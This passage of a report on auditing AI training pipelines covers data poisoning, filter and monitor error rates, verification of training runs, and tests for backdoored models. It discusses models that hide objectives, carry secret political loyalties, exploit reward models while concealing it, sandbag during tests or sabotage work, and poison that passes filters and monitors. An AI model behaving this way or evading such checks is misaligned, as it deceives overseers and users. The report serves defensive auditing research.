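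Repetition can also be evidence that a document is trustworthy. The agencies suggest that a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to control many sites. The developer would have to count the independent sites before deleting the copies. For ordinary text, this rule would exclude most legitimate pages, since they appear in only one place.

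### Reading a sample by hand

People can notice oddities that nobody wrote a filter for, but they can read only a tiny share of the data. Suppose a share p of the documents is bad and an auditor reads n documents at random. Each document has a chance of 1 − p of being good, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad document is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

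In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If a dataset of a billion documents contained that many, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 12 million documents, which at a minute each is a century of work for one person.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If an auditor checks n documents and finds none bad, they can be 95% confident that the bad share of the dataset is below about 3/n. For 10,000 documents from a dataset of a billion, that limit is about 300,000 bad documents, over a thousand times the number that might be enough.

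Small samples work well for estimating common things, but they can easily miss rare ones. Zhang and colleagues used a standard formula to calculate how many posts they had to label to estimate a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. They needed 382 posts from a collection of about 65,000 and 384 from one of about 271,000, so the size of the collection hardly mattered. An auditor can use samples of this size to estimate how much of a dataset is in Spanish, or how much of it is advertising. But if a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 bad ones, a sample of 384 has only about a 0.01% chance of including any of them.

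An auditor is much more likely to find bad examples in a small dataset. If 250 of 100,000 post-training examples are bad, an auditor needs to read only about 1,200 for a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes about three days. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent on post-training data than on random web pages.

Provenance records help even more, because auditors can use them to decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that served junk or deliberately false material to AI crawlers. They also found one such page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. They knew which addresses to search for because people had posted them on Reddit. Someone reading Common Crawl at random would almost certainly have missed all 564 documents.

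These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, the 12 million becomes 24 million. The NSA and its partners warn that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a model learns. Draganov and colleagues say their poisoned samples looked benign to them, but they didn't formally test whether other reviewers would notice anything.

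### What a filter lets through

A program can check every document, but its errors add up at this scale. If a filter has a true positive rate of t, it misses a share 1 − t of the bad documents. For 250 bad documents to get past it, the dataset must contain 250/(1 − t) before filtering. The table shows the results for a dataset with a billion good documents and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them.

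| True positive rate | Bad documents that must arrive for 250 to survive | Bad documents flagged | Good documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 10 million | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 24,750 | 10 million | about 1 in 400 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 249,750 | 10 million | about 1 in 40 |

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens, for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and protected by a filter with a true positive rate of 99.9%. An attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, which they describe as merely 0.00029% of the data, and they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let enough through. But the attacker would still have to supply a thousand times as much text as without the filter, which would stop some attackers and leave many more traces of those who persist.

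Their calculation assumes that the filter never flags good data. They acknowledge that real filters do, and argue that even fairly good filters would therefore make the model less capable. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting 10 million documents out of a billion removes only 1% of the data, and developers already discard far more for being repetitive or badly written.

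Deletion does more damage if the false positives are all of one kind. In Draganov and colleagues' study, the word filter tended to flag answers formatted like computer code. A developer who deleted everything it flagged could end up with a model that is worse at programming. An auditor should therefore check which topics and languages a filter removes most, as well as the overall rate.

Ten million false alarms are a serious problem for an audit, which has to produce findings that someone can act on. At a 99% true positive rate, a reviewer would read about 400 flagged documents for each one that was actually bad. Reading all the flagged documents would take one person more than 80 years.

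Running a second filter on the flagged documents can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 10 million good documents to 100,000 and keep about 24,500 of the 24,750 bad ones, so about one flag in five would be correct. But if the developer removes only what both filters flag, a bad document gets through when either filter misses it. The combined true positive rate falls to about 98%, and about 12,600 bad documents need to arrive for an attack to succeed, instead of 25,000. The developer can avoid this by deleting everything the first filter flags and using the second only to choose what people read.

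### Whether the assumptions hold

The table assumes that every bad document has the same chance of detection and that the filter's mistakes are independent. If so, between about 220 and 280 of 25,000 bad documents would nearly always get past the filter. But documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other. A filter with an average true positive rate of 99% might catch every document of 99 kinds and none of the hundredth, and an attacker who used the hundredth kind would need only 250 documents.

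An attacker who knows how a filter works can look for gaps in it, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. In production, such a monitor is one of several defences.

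The resemblance between bad documents can also help the defender. If 25,000 bad documents arrive and the filter catches 24,750, the remaining 250 probably share a domain, author or date with some of those it caught. An auditor with good provenance records may be able to find the rest by examining the flagged documents. This is impossible if the filter deletes documents without keeping a record, so developers should keep the rejected documents, or at least their source addresses, until an auditor has looked at them.

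The figure of 250 documents may also not hold for commercial models or more complex backdoors. Hu and colleagues planted a more complex behaviour, and in their largest model some effect remained when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even larger models may need less poison, though nobody has shown this at commercial scale.

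Other kinds of tampering work differently. The effect of the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 had about as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of their tests, every sample was poisoned. An outsider who slips a few hundred pages into a web crawl couldn't come near those proportions, but a supplier who delivers a whole dataset could. The figure of 250 is therefore a sensible basis for planning against backdoors from the public web, but it is a poor guide to what a dishonest supplier could do.

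### When bad data looks ordinary

The true positive rates of 99% and 99.9% are also assumptions, and the rates in published tests range from 100% to almost zero. The filters did best on the conspicuous planted token. In the same study, no main filter caught more than 6% of samples whose poison had no visible content. The filters flagged similar shares of clean data, so they did little better than random selection on these samples.

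Developers' routine filters can do just as badly on data that is plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined code from a public service that feeds deliberately flawed material to AI crawlers. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open project that trains models to write code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The flawed files passed because they had the form of proper code, which was mainly what the filters checked.

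With a filter like that, only 267 bad documents have to enter the pipeline for 250 to pass. A developer therefore can't count its ordinary quality filters as an inspection for tampering. Flawed code is not necessarily a backdoor, though, and the pass rate doesn't show what a model would learn from it.

An auditor could catch more of this material by testing the claims in the documents, such as by running a sample of the code or checking stated facts against a trusted source. The NSA and its partners recommend fact-checking and comparing sources, and they advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. Such checks take a lot of work per document, so they suit small, important datasets better than a whole web crawl. They would also miss poison in documents that contain no errors.

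### Outnumbering the bad data

Inspection will miss some poisoned samples. If the poisoned samples are few, the agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. This may work for the kind of poison that Draganov and colleagues studied, but extra clean text gave no protection in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds certain kinds of clean data.

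Auditors often receive data in separate deliveries and may approve them one at a time. For example, a developer might train a small model on a new delivery alone and add the delivery to the main dataset if nothing looks wrong. Clarke and colleagues' result means this trial could miss a danger that appears only in the combined data. The developer should therefore run the trial on the same mixture as the real training run and repeat it if the mixture changes, even if only clean data is added.

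## Checking that the recorded data produced the model

Hashing and inspection check only the stored data. If an engineer also trains the model on a few thousand files missing from the manifest, the manifest still matches and the recorded data is still clean, but the model may have a backdoor.

More detailed records don't close this gap by themselves. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that lists the documents used in each training step, with a hash of the weights after the step. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor can confirm that the chain is unbroken and ends at the finished model. But the ledger doesn't prove that the trainer computed each step correctly, so an entry could list 1,000 documents for a step that used 1,001.

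### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. Repeating all of it from new random starting weights would not help, because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different weights end at different and equally valid models. A short stretch from a known checkpoint is easier to check, because the starting weights, data and settings almost completely determine the result. The procedure is:

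1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the data and the code. It also fixes the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices).
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints that divide the run into, say, 1,000 segments. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer state, a set of running averages that influence the next updates.
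3. After training, the developer publishes one hash that covers all the checkpoints in order, and can no longer change any of them.
4. Only then does the auditor choose segments at random.
5. For each chosen segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for checking contractors who fine-tune models. Each training segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, and the first and last checkpoints must match the declared starting model and the delivered model. Any unrecorded training therefore has to happen inside a segment, where a re-run could expose it.

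The auditor still has to pick an altered segment to re-run. The table shows the odds of catching one in a training run of 1,000 segments, assuming that a re-run always reveals the alteration.

| Altered segments | Chance that re-running 50 finds at least one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 29 |

Re-running 5% of the segments takes about 5% of the original computation. If a training run cost $100 million, the auditor would spend about $5 million for a 5% chance of finding a single altered segment, and $95 million for a 95% chance. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights in the checkpoints would take up about two petabytes, and the optimizer state usually takes up more space.

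A low chance of detection may still deter some people. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Su and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a contractor who leaves a deposit. For one small fine-tuning job, they estimate that a deposit of about $2,400 would make cheating unprofitable if auditors re-ran 1% of the segments, or about $490 if they re-ran 5%. These figures assume that the cheater wants money, and a state that needs only one successful backdoor is unlikely to care about losing a deposit.

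Like a matching hash, a matching re-run doesn't show that the recorded data was free of poison.

### Why an honest re-run rarely matches exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from the left gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

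An AI chip splits each large sum among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on its design and on timing. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can produce different numbers if it schedules the work differently. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that drivers and other system software can also change the results, and the differences compound over millions of steps. A different hash after a re-run is therefore not evidence of tampering.

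### Three early proposals

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes that the trainer keep checkpoints and a list of the data used in each step. The verifier replays selected updates and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. A trainer might still invent a log that passes this check, so the verifier also needs evidence that the recorded history is real. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having individual chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of their part of the weights during training, so that an invented history would also have to match those snapshots.

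Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took a different approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), using the fact that a model briefly memorises the data it has just seen. If a checkpoint comes right after a certain batch of documents in the record, it should predict those documents unusually well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists both this check and another from the same work, which confirms that the order of the data was random.

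Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* why this is a poor defence against poisoning. A model can show the expected memory of every recorded document and still have trained on others. In their tests, the memorisation method couldn't reliably detect added data.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a way to remove the rounding differences. "Optimistic" means that the customer accepts the result unless an auditor's re-run contradicts it. The trainer rounds intermediate results to discard small differences and records its rounding decisions so that the auditor's chip can repeat them. These records take up a lot of space. Su and colleagues calculate that the method needs more than 1,100 times as much storage as their own method and adds 4.75 times as much computing for verification.

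Cankaya would instead record how the developer set up the calculation, including the chip type, the software versions, how the work was split among chips, and how many examples the model processed together. With this information, software can imitate the original chip's rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model generating answers, which is simpler than training. Banerjee and Aarne also consider exactly repeatable training promising, but say it needs more research.

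### Setting a tolerance, and what it can hide

Until exact re-runs are practical, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to allow. Su and colleagues compare the gradient at the checkpoint the trainer recorded with the gradient at the checkpoint the auditor's re-run produced. A gradient shows how a batch of data would change each weight.

To set the limits, they first train honestly for a few segments and replay those segments on ten types of chip from two manufacturers. They record the largest difference for each weight, work out how these differences are distributed, and triple the result for safety. The auditor compares the whole distribution with the limits because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

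Honest trainers will occasionally fail the check. Even before tripling the limits, Su and colleagues rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. But tripled limits based on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest segments on a general instruction dataset. At that rate, an auditor who re-ran 50 segments would have about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore recalibrate the limits when the data changes, and repeat a failed segment on other hardware before accusing anyone.

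Tampering that stays within the limits will pass. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer who knew the limits and tried to switch the model's prediction to a chosen wrong answer in 100 cases where the model had been nearly undecided. With no check, 86% of these attempts succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. A memorisation check didn't reduce this figure.

A limit on the overall distance between the weights, as in proof-of-learning, worked only for short segments. No attempts to cheat succeeded when the auditor compared the weights after every step, but 31% succeeded with segments of 400 steps and all succeeded with segments of 2,000. Even when the trainer is honest, differences build up over a longer segment, so the auditor has to allow a larger distance, which a dishonest trainer can exploit. With limits on the gradients, no attempts succeeded at any length up to 2,000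 steps.

This is encouraging, but the test changed individual answers rather than planting a backdoor. The system also covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients, not direct attacks on the optimizer state.

Su and colleagues estimate that their checks would add 14.3% to the compute for a million-step run if five auditors each re-ran 5% of the segments. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage from about 90 terabytes to under 50 gigabytes. These estimates are for fine-tuning only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Checkpoints for training a whole frontier model would be far larger, and the auditor would need enough chips to run the model.

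### Replaying updates during training

Liu and Sharma avoid storing most checkpoints by checking updates during the run. A program running alongside the training software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer state. The program replays about 1% of updates, choosing them by an unpredictable draw made after it has recorded each update. It signs every record and adds it to a chain, which an outside auditor can check without repeating any training.

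The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two chips. The system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It detected added, removed or substituted data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning.

Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If 250 poisoned documents fell in 250 different updates, replaying 1% of updates would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If they all fell in the same update, the chance would be 1%.

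The recording program also runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. They designed the system mainly to make published research more trustworthy, for which the assumption seems reasonable. It is much less safe if the suspect is a state or an executive with full control of the machines.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. If a developer could prove a whole training run this way, the auditor wouldn't have to rely on samples, and the developer could keep its data secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit. In this system, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about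 the data and receive answers with proofs.

The main obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. Cankaya cites another system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens once, without any training. A large training run processes trillions of tokens.

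### Signed statements from protected hardware

In hardware attestation, a protected processor signs a statement of what code and data a computer used. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware and the main system files. It then links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights, and signs the result. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved software and the recorded dataset.

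This avoids the rounding problem, because nobody has to repeat the training. But the auditor has to trust several things:

- The manufacturer made the chip properly, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- Nobody with physical access has interfered with the server.
- The approved software has no flaw that would let someone slip in extra data.
- The starting model is sound, because a statement about fine-tuning doesn't cover the training that came before it.

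Su and colleagues note recent evidence that AI programs in protected hardware can be vulnerable to attacks through the chip's internal workings or the host computer. Cankaya thinks rival states should not rely on chips that both sides have to trust, and would instead have each side process the same evidence on its own hardware and compare the results. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuitry, and that the flaw is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A company checking a contractor has much less reason to distrust the chip's manufacturer.

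The signed statement from Aguirre and Millet's system identifies the data but doesn't show that it is harmless, so they go too far in claiming that a verifier could use the system to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data. The prototype covered only fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it. In April 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* still described hardware attestation as promising but unavailable at the scale of frontier training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that records from protected chips might one day show whether a developer trained a model to follow a particular published specification, but calls a practical method for this an open problem.

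### Testing whether a named collection was used

An auditor without access to the training run can look for traces of the data in the finished model. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text outside it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) sets out a method that uses this difference and limits the rate of false accusations.

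The auditor divides each document into chunks and uses several scores to measure how well the model predicts each chunk. The auditor combines these scores using a formula fitted to documents already known to be in or out of the training data. The chunk scores are then combined into one score for the document, with extra weight given to a few strong matches, because a model may have memorized only a few passages of a long text.

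Next, the auditor compares this score with the scores of n documents that the model definitely did not train on. If k of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is:

(1 + k) / (n + 1)

For example, if 3 of 99 unused documents score at least as high as the tested document, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If the tested document was not in the training data, a p-value this low would occur at most 4% of the time.

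To test a whole collection, the auditor measures the difference between its scores and those of the unused documents. The auditor then pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

To identify individual documents that the model trained on, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values of the m documents from smallest to largest, finds the last position r where the p-value is no more than 0.10 × r/m, and flags every document up to that position. On average, at most 10% of the flagged documents will be ones that the model did not train on.

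These guarantees require the unused documents to resemble the tested ones in everything except whether the model trained on them. If the tested documents are on easier topics, for instance, the model may predict them better for that reason alone. In one experiment with medical questions and answers, a comparison set with too many long answers raised the share of false accusations above 10%.

The method works much better on fine-tuning data than on pre-training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, Niu and colleagues identified 53% of the medical records used to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 16% of the scientific papers used to pre-train a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Testing a collection is easier than testing a single document. When half of the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time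 with 100. Even then, the auditor could name fewer than 10% of the papers the model had trained on.

These tests are little help in finding unknown additions, because the auditor needs a copy of the suspect documents and whoever added them is unlikely to provide one. Testing a huge collection that might include them wouldn't work either. When 10% of a collection of synthetic texts had been in the training data, the test raised an alarm only 9% to 26% of the time, compared with the 5% allowed for false alarms. 250 poisoned documents among a million others would make up only 0.025% of the collection.

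The tests are more useful when the auditor already has a specific suspicion. For example, if a developer says that it rejected a supplier's delivery, the auditor can test whether the model was trained on it anyway.

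## Testing the trained model and tracing behaviour back to data

Checks on records, data and training all rely on evidence from the pipeline, and anyone who tampered with the pipeline may have tampered with that evidence too. A pipeline audit therefore also examines the finished model. If tampering changed how the model behaves, the change is in the weights, whether it came from a web page, a supplier, an engineer or a swapped checkpoint. For a buyer who receives a model without its training data, testing the model may be the only possible check, although it will miss a backdoor unless a test happens to include the trigger.

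### How the tests work

In a black-box test, the auditor sends text to the model and studies the answers. The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it has a hidden purpose, but it may have learned to deny this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compare several less direct techniques:

- **Prefilling:** the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.
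- **Text completion:** the auditor leaves out the markers that divide a chat into turns, so the model simply continues a piece of text.
- **User-turn sampling:** the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal what kind of conversations it learned from.
- **Automated auditing:** another AI model holds long conversations with the model under test, and a judge scores them. Petri, an open-source tool, works this way.

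In a white-box test, the auditor also studies activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that recognises one pattern in the activations, such as one associated with deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. If features for government regulation are active on unrelated prompts, the auditor has a reason to ask the model about regulation. In steering, the auditor adds a pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, to see how the answers change.

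### Searching for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared black-box tests of a model with inspection of its training data. Their test models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician when a conversation met a particular condition, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The three main models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time in conversations designed to bring it out.

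The researchers gave the auditor five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five static techniques, in which the prompts don't adapt to the answers. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times, which gave 30 answers for each technique on each model.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection by static tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
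| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Confirmation of a known loyalty, not a search |

Across all seven models with the loyalty, the first three levels produced no detections in 3,150 answers. Even an auditor who knew when the loyalty would appear could not find it without knowing whom it served. At level 4, direct questioning worked best, but the five techniques together succeeded in only about 21 of 450 answers from the three main models.

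Zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and ten prompts cover few of the questions an auditor might ask. The automated audits could explore more, with 20 Petri conversations per model and level, but they did no better. At the first three levels, Petri's scores for the loyal models were close to those for untampered ones, and the loyal behaviour never appeared.

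At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor needs a comparison before accusing anyone. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the static tests on one model with four other politicians' names. The detection rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others.

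An auditor could use this comparison to search through a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, the search would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitively expensive, though a large developer could probably afford one of this size. The search would still fail if the real beneficiary or condition was missing from the list.

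### What the data monitor found

For the other half of the comparison, a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set and rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Lamerton and Roger then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 came from the poisoned part of the data.

| Share of training data poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
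|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that data monitoring reliably identifies poison and can serve as a primary line of defence. Nine correct flags are weak evidence for this. With one correct flag out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's precision runs from about 1% to 91%.

The study reports only precision, but the expected number of poisoned conversations allows a rough estimate of the other error rates. The three samples together should have contained about 22, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false positive rate of about 2%. Precision fell because poisoned conversations became rarer, and there is no sign that the monitor got worse.

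The same error rates would give much lower precision on a realistic dataset. In a post-training set of 100,000 examples with 250 poisoned, the monitor would flag about 100 poisoned examples and 2,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 21 would be correct. In a web-scale dataset of a billion documents with 250 poisoned, about one flag in 200,000 would be correct.

The poisoned conversations were also fairly easy to recognise because they openly encouraged harmful acts. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the monitor might not catch subtler poison, like the kind that Draganov and colleagues' filters mostly missed.

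Still, reading 100 conversations gave the auditor a reason to investigate, which thousands of answers from the models had not. This is good evidence for letting auditors see post-training data, where a dishonest supplier could plausibly provide several per cent of the examples, but only weak evidence for letting them see web crawls.

### Whether deeper access helps

In a well-known test of this question at Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams with different levels of access investigate a model with a hidden objective. According to Anthropic, the model exploited flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and concealed that it did so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, examining the model's internals could recover the objective, but direct questioning never worked under realistic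 conditions.

This supports giving auditors more than chat access to the model. But four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, especially since the teams may have differed in skill.

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Their AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

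The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool was text completion with a helper model that generated many varied prompts, which raised the rate to 58.0%. White-box tools were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models where they helped most, and reduced it on others. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

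White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the black-box tools that used a helper model. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

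These success rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's, probably because many of the hidden behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. Allowing the investigator ten guesses also raises the rates. In a real audit nobody marks the guesses, so an auditor with ten theories would still have to find out which was right. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

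*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured false accusations of sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours with black-box tests and probes, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging, partly because the first team had given the models odd but harmless behaviours.

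The second team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The team identified the sandbagging model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was easier to remove sandbagging than to prove that a model was doing it. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the game with partners, notes that outside testers don't always have the access they need to train a model.

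Audits work better on models that don't conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and flagged neither of the two that did not. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, so the result shows that such an audit can rule out open sabotage, but not that it would catch a carefully hidden backdoor.

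### Looking for backdoors in the weights

TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, was the largest public effort to detect backdoors by examining the model itself. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models from other developers and can't see the training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches.

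Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Typically, a team collects clean and backdoored models, measures properties of their weights, and trains a detector to tell the two groups apart. This is fast, but it has worked best on small models and with a good set of reference models. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out. A developer with one new frontier model has no collection of clean models of the same kind to compare it with.

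Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. An algorithm tries an input, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards an unwanted output, adjusts the input to push harder, and repeats. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It also takes far more computing. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, so the algorithm can explore only a tiny fraction of them. A trigger may also be a subject or a situation, with no fixed wording to find.

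Both approaches produced false alarms because ordinary models have accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors. These weaknesses are real flaws, but finding one does not prove tampering. For example, an image classifier trained on images where cows always appear on grass may label a picture "cow" because it contains grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger.

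The detectors' scores also depended heavily on the test models. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one round on language models, the four best detectors scored 1. The testers then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less consistently, and the scores fell, in the worst case to the level of random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

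Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. Their programme didn't cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore very weak evidence about a current frontier model.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

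An auditor's task is easier with access to the model before the suspect training. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, describe a black-box method that compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They designed it for poison that makes a model insert particular content whenever it performs a particular task. For example, one of their test models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the verses it wrote. The auditor doesn't know the task or the content in advance, and proceeds as follows:

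1. The auditor draws up a list of candidate tasks, 141 in the study, with up to 30 prompts for each.
2. The base model writes a short answer to each prompt. Both models then read the same answer, and the auditor compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token.
3. The auditor averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages.
4. For each of the three, the auditor collects 90 answers from each model and looks for words or short phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.
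5. If any such phrase occurs in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor flags the model.

The last two steps are necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues flagged 21 of 30 clean models when they skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, but only one when they used the shortlist.

The full method identified the targeted task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the misses were on models where the attack had barely worked. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the targeted task, and the method identified the task in 45 of these. A method that searches for trigger phrases flagged none of the 18 poisoned models the researchers tried it on, because this kind of poison has no trigger phrase.

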